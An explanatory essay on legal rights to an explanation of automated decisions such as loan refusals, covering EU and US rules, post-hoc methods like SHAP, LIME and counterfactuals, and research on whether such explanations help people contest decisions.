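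In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees many lenders, advised that a lender may not use a complex model if the model prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but there is no longer an official statement that they must give up a model they can't explain.

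Some states are adding their own rules. In California, companies that use automated technology for significant decisions must meet new requirements from January 1, 2027, according to Rijo. They will have to notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain the logic and the outcome on request. The requirements will affect lenders less than employers, because the state's privacy act exempts much of the financial data that federal laws already cover. Colorado's rules are also due in 2027. The version its legislature passed in 2024 would have required organisations to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, let people correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

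### What a lender must do if it cannot explain its model

In CK's case the company did not want to explain its score, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a company can't. They said how to handle trade secrets but not models that nobody understands. The 2019 Austrian ruling criticised Dun & Bradstreet for failing, at the very least, to say properly why it couldn't provide the information. This leaves a lender a little room to argue that, if it can't explain a score, it may give the reasons why it can't instead.

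Judges should be reluctant to accept that argument. It would free a company from its duty to explain because it had chosen a model it doesn't understand, and give other companies a reason to do the same. The more natural reading is that a company that owes people an explanation may not use a model to decide about them if it can't explain the model's decisions. On that reading, EU law leads to the same result as the guidance the CFPB withdrew.

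A lender with a neural network that people cannot interpret has three main ways to respond. One is to replace the network with an interpretable model, which is often nearly as accurate when the data are facts in a table.

The lender can keep the network and offer counterfactual explanations. It runs the network again with different data and finds, say, that the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned €200 more a month. The judges mentioned this kind of information with approval. But it shows only one change that would have altered the result for one applicant, and someone else with the same income might still be refused. It is doubtful whether this alone explains the procedure and principles the lender applied.

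The lender can instead have an employee make the final decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation might then no longer apply, even though the applicant would understand the decision no better. But if the employee almost always follows the score, the review may be only a formality. For consumer loans, the new directive requires an explanation either way.

The radish rule raises a different problem, because the lender can explain it fully. It can tell the applicant that it adds ten points for radishes in the last grocery order, that hers had none, and that she was six points short. This meets the Court's standard, since she knows which data the lender used, how it used them and what would have changed the result. Under the American rules, "no radishes in last grocery order" might be a sufficient reason, like the age of a car.

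She can now check the order and ask for a correction if it is wrong. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be relevant, so even if the order is right, she could argue that radishes are not relevant to a loan. The right to an explanation doesn't settle that dispute.

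## What explanation methods can and cannot tell the person affected

A loan applicant can have a right to an explanation and still receive one that is of little use to her. If the lender uses a neural network that nobody can interpret, its explanations usually come from a separate program that runs the network many times on altered data and summarises the results. Whether these post-hoc explanations are good enough depends on what people want to do with them.

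### What people need an explanation for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in 2022. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) says she bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to act and plead for themselves. For this, people need to know the rules well enough to plan for a better result next time, which researchers call recourse. They also need to be able to contest a decision that has already gone against them.

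Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who govern others also owe explanations to the public as a whole. Power threatens freedom and equality unless those who hold it follow rules and have the public's authority, and citizens can't sensibly give or withdraw that authority if they can't check how officials or companies use it. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

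Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applies, what data it uses, who is responsible for it and whether a small change in the data would reverse a decision. He doesn't ask for every technical detail. He compares a community that relies on opaque models to someone who makes every choice by horoscope. Such a person may do well but is less self-determining than one who understands her choices.

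Documents about a system can meet much of this need. An applicant who was refused a loan also wants to know about her own case, and post-hoc methods are designed to help with that.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros (i) and her years at her current address (y):

score = 10 + 10i + 2iy

Applicants need at least 50 points. A woman who earns €2,000 and has lived at her address for three years gets 10 + 20 + 12 = 42, so the lender refuses her. On average, applicants earn €3,000 and have lived at their address for five years. If income and time at an address are unrelated, the average score is 70. The lender keeps the formula secret, but the methods below only need to run the model, so they would work the same way on a network.

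Feature attribution divides the 28 points between her score and the average among the facts about her. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the average and fills in her facts one at a time. Filling in her income lowers the score from 70 to 50, and adding her years at the address lowers it to 42. In that order, income costs her 20 points and the address 8. In the reverse order, the address costs 12 and income 16. SHAP takes the average over both orders, which gives −18 for income and −10 for the address. For a model with d facts, the value for fact j is

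Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of the other facts, and v(J) is the average score when only the facts in J are filled in. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in J come before j. With 100 facts there are 2⁹⁹ such sets for each fact, so programs normally have to estimate the values. The result is also easy to misread, because an average income would raise her score by 16 points, to 58, rather than by 18.

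A local approximation replaces the model with a weighted sum that roughly matches it for people very similar to her. A program called LIME invents such people, runs the model on each and fits the weights to the results. Here it would find approximately

score ≈ 42 + 16(i − 2) + 4(y − 3)

An extra €100 a month is therefore worth about 1.6 points to her, and an extra year is worth 4 points. For the average applicant the weights would be 20 and 6, so she can't use her own weights to work out how the lender treats other people.

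She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,500 a month, or with five years at the same address. This is the most useful of the three methods for recourse, but it can mislead her if changing one fact also changes another. If she has to move house to take a better-paid job, her years at the address go back to zero, and she will then need €4,000 a month to get the loan.

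### How little an explanation can rule out

The applicant cannot see the formula, so she has to infer from the explanation how the model behaves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what she can safely conclude. It compares all the models she considers possible that would give her the same score with the subset that would also produce the same explanation. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it can narrow down what the model might predict for a random sample of other people.

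Common explanations are provably not informative in this sense if the model can be arbitrarily complex. In the table, a decision tree is a model that reaches a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions it uses for any one person.

| Explanation | Not informative if she knows only that the model is | Informative if she also knows that |
|---|---|---|
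| Exact weights at her data point, which a local approximation estimates | smooth | the weights are limited and cannot change quickly from person to person |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual | smooth, or a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or no smaller change would have reversed the decision |

The proof for the weights starts with any smooth model that gives her 42 points and any finite list of other applicants. If none of them has exactly her data, there is a gap between her and the nearest one, who might earn €2,010. Someone can change the model inside this gap alone, so that its weights at her data point become 16 and 4. If the change covers only a euro or so of income, it need not alter any score by more than a few hundredths of a point. The new model gives her the score and explanation she received,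 and it makes the same predictions as the original for everyone on the list. Because this works for any starting model, the explanation doesn't rule out any set of predictions for those people.

An ordinary counterfactual has a similar weakness. She learns that €2,500 would have been enough, but the model might still refuse her at €2,600. The lender could tell her more by guaranteeing that no smaller change would work, but programs that search for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either, since the theorems hold for any finite number of them.

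Günther and colleagues recommend giving people extra information about the model, such as how simple or stable it is. If the lender could prove that neither a higher income nor more years at an address ever lowers a score, the counterfactual would show that the lender accepts everyone with at least €2,500 a month and three years at the same address.

The theorems cover only what the person affected can conclude with certainty. Real models are rarely as erratic as the worst case, so an explanation may still be a reasonable basis for a guess. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations help developers look for faults, and they leave probable conclusions to later research. Their work is also limited to data in tables. With images, even a perfect counterfactual can be useless to people, because it may be an adversarial example that looks just like the original.

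### Understanding a decision and contesting it

To contest a decision, a person needs information that gives others a good reason to review it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs. The hiring software had used personality tests, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual explanation could have shown that he would have got an interview if his test result had been better. He would still have had to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

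One counterfactual is enough to support some claims. If a model rejected a woman but would have accepted her had she been a man, with everything else the same, she has grounds for a challenge. The theorems about other applicants don't weaken her case, because it concerns only how the model treats her.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A lending model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With ten suspect traits, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. The lender also has a reason to pick a counterfactual that won't cause it trouble. It can truthfully tell her that earning €500 more a month would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

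Huang and Grote also imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can therefore argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but only because doctors know why the diet matters.

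Explanations can also reveal a model's mistakes without showing that it was wrong about a particular person. Suppose a local approximation shows that the applicant would have scored higher if she had asked for a larger loan, which seems backwards to her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that even if she is right, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models make some errors, so the lender can admit this and still stand by its decision to refuse her the loan.

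They identify three kinds of evidence that give stronger grounds for overturning a decision:

- Disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, apart from arbitrary choices, and 30 of them accept her. Whichever answer her data really support, at least 30 of the models get it wrong.
- Wrong data. She can show that the lender's record is false and that the model accepts her once someone corrects it.
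- Facts the model did not consider. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts of the essay.

The first kind is not decisive, because the lender can reply that 70 models also produce a refusal. An almost even split among the models would be more persuasive. The third kind is hard to use against an uninterpretable pattern. Wrong data is the most practical ground, and she doesn't need an explanation to find the error if the lender shows her the file.

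### Explanations, evidence and appeals

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines the effect of evidence in 168 legal cases from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, involving algorithms in areas such as hiring, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' records, academic surveys and journalism, and kept cases in which an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision, someone formally challenged it, and the case had a documented outcome or enough history to classify.

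Success meant a favourable judgment, order or regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. People had full access to evidence if they obtained the system's input data, its results, and either its logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they obtained only the results or could infer patterns from overall figures.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
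| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among finished cases, people with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). The one success without access followed a mass lockout from benefits in California, which officials reversed under political pressure. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from much liability for what users post.

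The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. People with access to evidence won 92 to 94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. They lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence.

Eleven finished cases are very few to compare with 109. If eight of the 17 unfinished cases without access succeed, the success rate will rise from 9% to 32%. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, with one listing 12 failures without access instead of 10. Stewart classified every case himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if people could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such a claim, so his measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

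Stewart says the contrast almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence but find nothing wrong may give up. The survey therefore doesn't show that access to evidence helps claimants win. He argues that people should have access anyway, because a claim should fail for lack of merit, not because the claimant couldn't see the evidence.

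Explanations may make people less likely to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports that researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, their average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Much of the effect on trust came from people feeling that the court respected them.

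That is welcome if the ruling is right, since a pointless appeal wastes time and money, but an explanation could also discourage someone from getting a wrong ruling corrected. The participants only imagined the ruling, so the experiment can't show which happens more often. Even those who received an explanation leaned towards appealing, with answers that were on average above the middle of the scale.

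### Giving reasons or letting people test the model

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) proposes asking for a justification instead of a technical explanation. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. SHAP values and weights concern how the conclusion was reached, and mainly help developers. Under Górski's "justifiable AI", a refused borrower would receive an argument that connects the facts of her case with the applicable law and contract terms, including which kinds of data the lender used and why they were relevant.

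Unlike a counterfactual, such an argument has to address relevance. EU consumer credit rules require relevant information about a borrower's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. That requirement would be an obstacle for the lender with the radish rule.

But a good argument for a refusal may have nothing to do with what determined the model's output. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications using logical rules, though he concedes that they can present false information as fact. A lender could then produce a convincing defence of almost any decision. Lazar argues that justifying a decision as acceptable is not enough, because people also need to know how those in power reached it and whether they had the authority to make it.

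Stewart proposes letting people test the model after it makes a harmful decision about them. They would have 30 days to request access to the version that made the decision. They could submit up to about 50 altered versions of their data and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. In his example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The higher score wouldn't automatically reverse the decision, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

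This solves the problem of lenders and employers choosing which counterfactual to reveal. It also gives people evidence they can check, because each test shows what the model does with that data. The company could still cheat by making the model behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and penalties to deter this.

Someone who suspects age discrimination can check for it with fifty tests, but fifty are too few for someone with no idea what to look for. A model that uses 100 facts has 4,950 pairs to test, and an uninterpretable pattern may involve many more than two facts at once. Huang and Grote, who also favour repeated tests, suggest help from case workers who know the law, the field and the model. A case worker might have told Behm to test the effect of his personality results. More tests would help too, but they could let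 people reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

### What post-hoc methods do well

Post-hoc methods work on almost any model, so an organisation can use them without giving up accuracy. They can be quite exact about a single result. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on several qualities. SHAP, if computed exactly, scored 5 for including the facts that influenced a result and 5 for leaving out those that did not. LIME scored 2 on each. LIME and DiCE, a program that finds counterfactuals, scored only 1 for stability, so similar applicants may receive quite different explanations. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, made by revising a first draft from ChatGPT.

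SHAP's high rating is compatible with the theorem, because SHAP values can correctly divide up the applicant's 28 missing points without showing how the model treats anyone else.

Some philosophers think that an explanation doesn't need to describe the model's workings. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starts from the fact that people usually explain one another's actions by what someone believed and wanted. Daniel Dennett pointed out that this also works for a chess computer. A player can predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided that it also matches what the system does. He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

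The theorems show that an explanation of one decision cannot guarantee anything about the next, but people can test whether it holds for similar cases. Suppose a lender says its network refused an applicant mainly because of her low income. An auditor can take 1,000 similar applications, raise the incomes on them and count how many the network now accepts. If it accepts 950, the explanation is a good guide to how the network treats such applicants, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The lender should stop using the explanation if the network accepts only 400.
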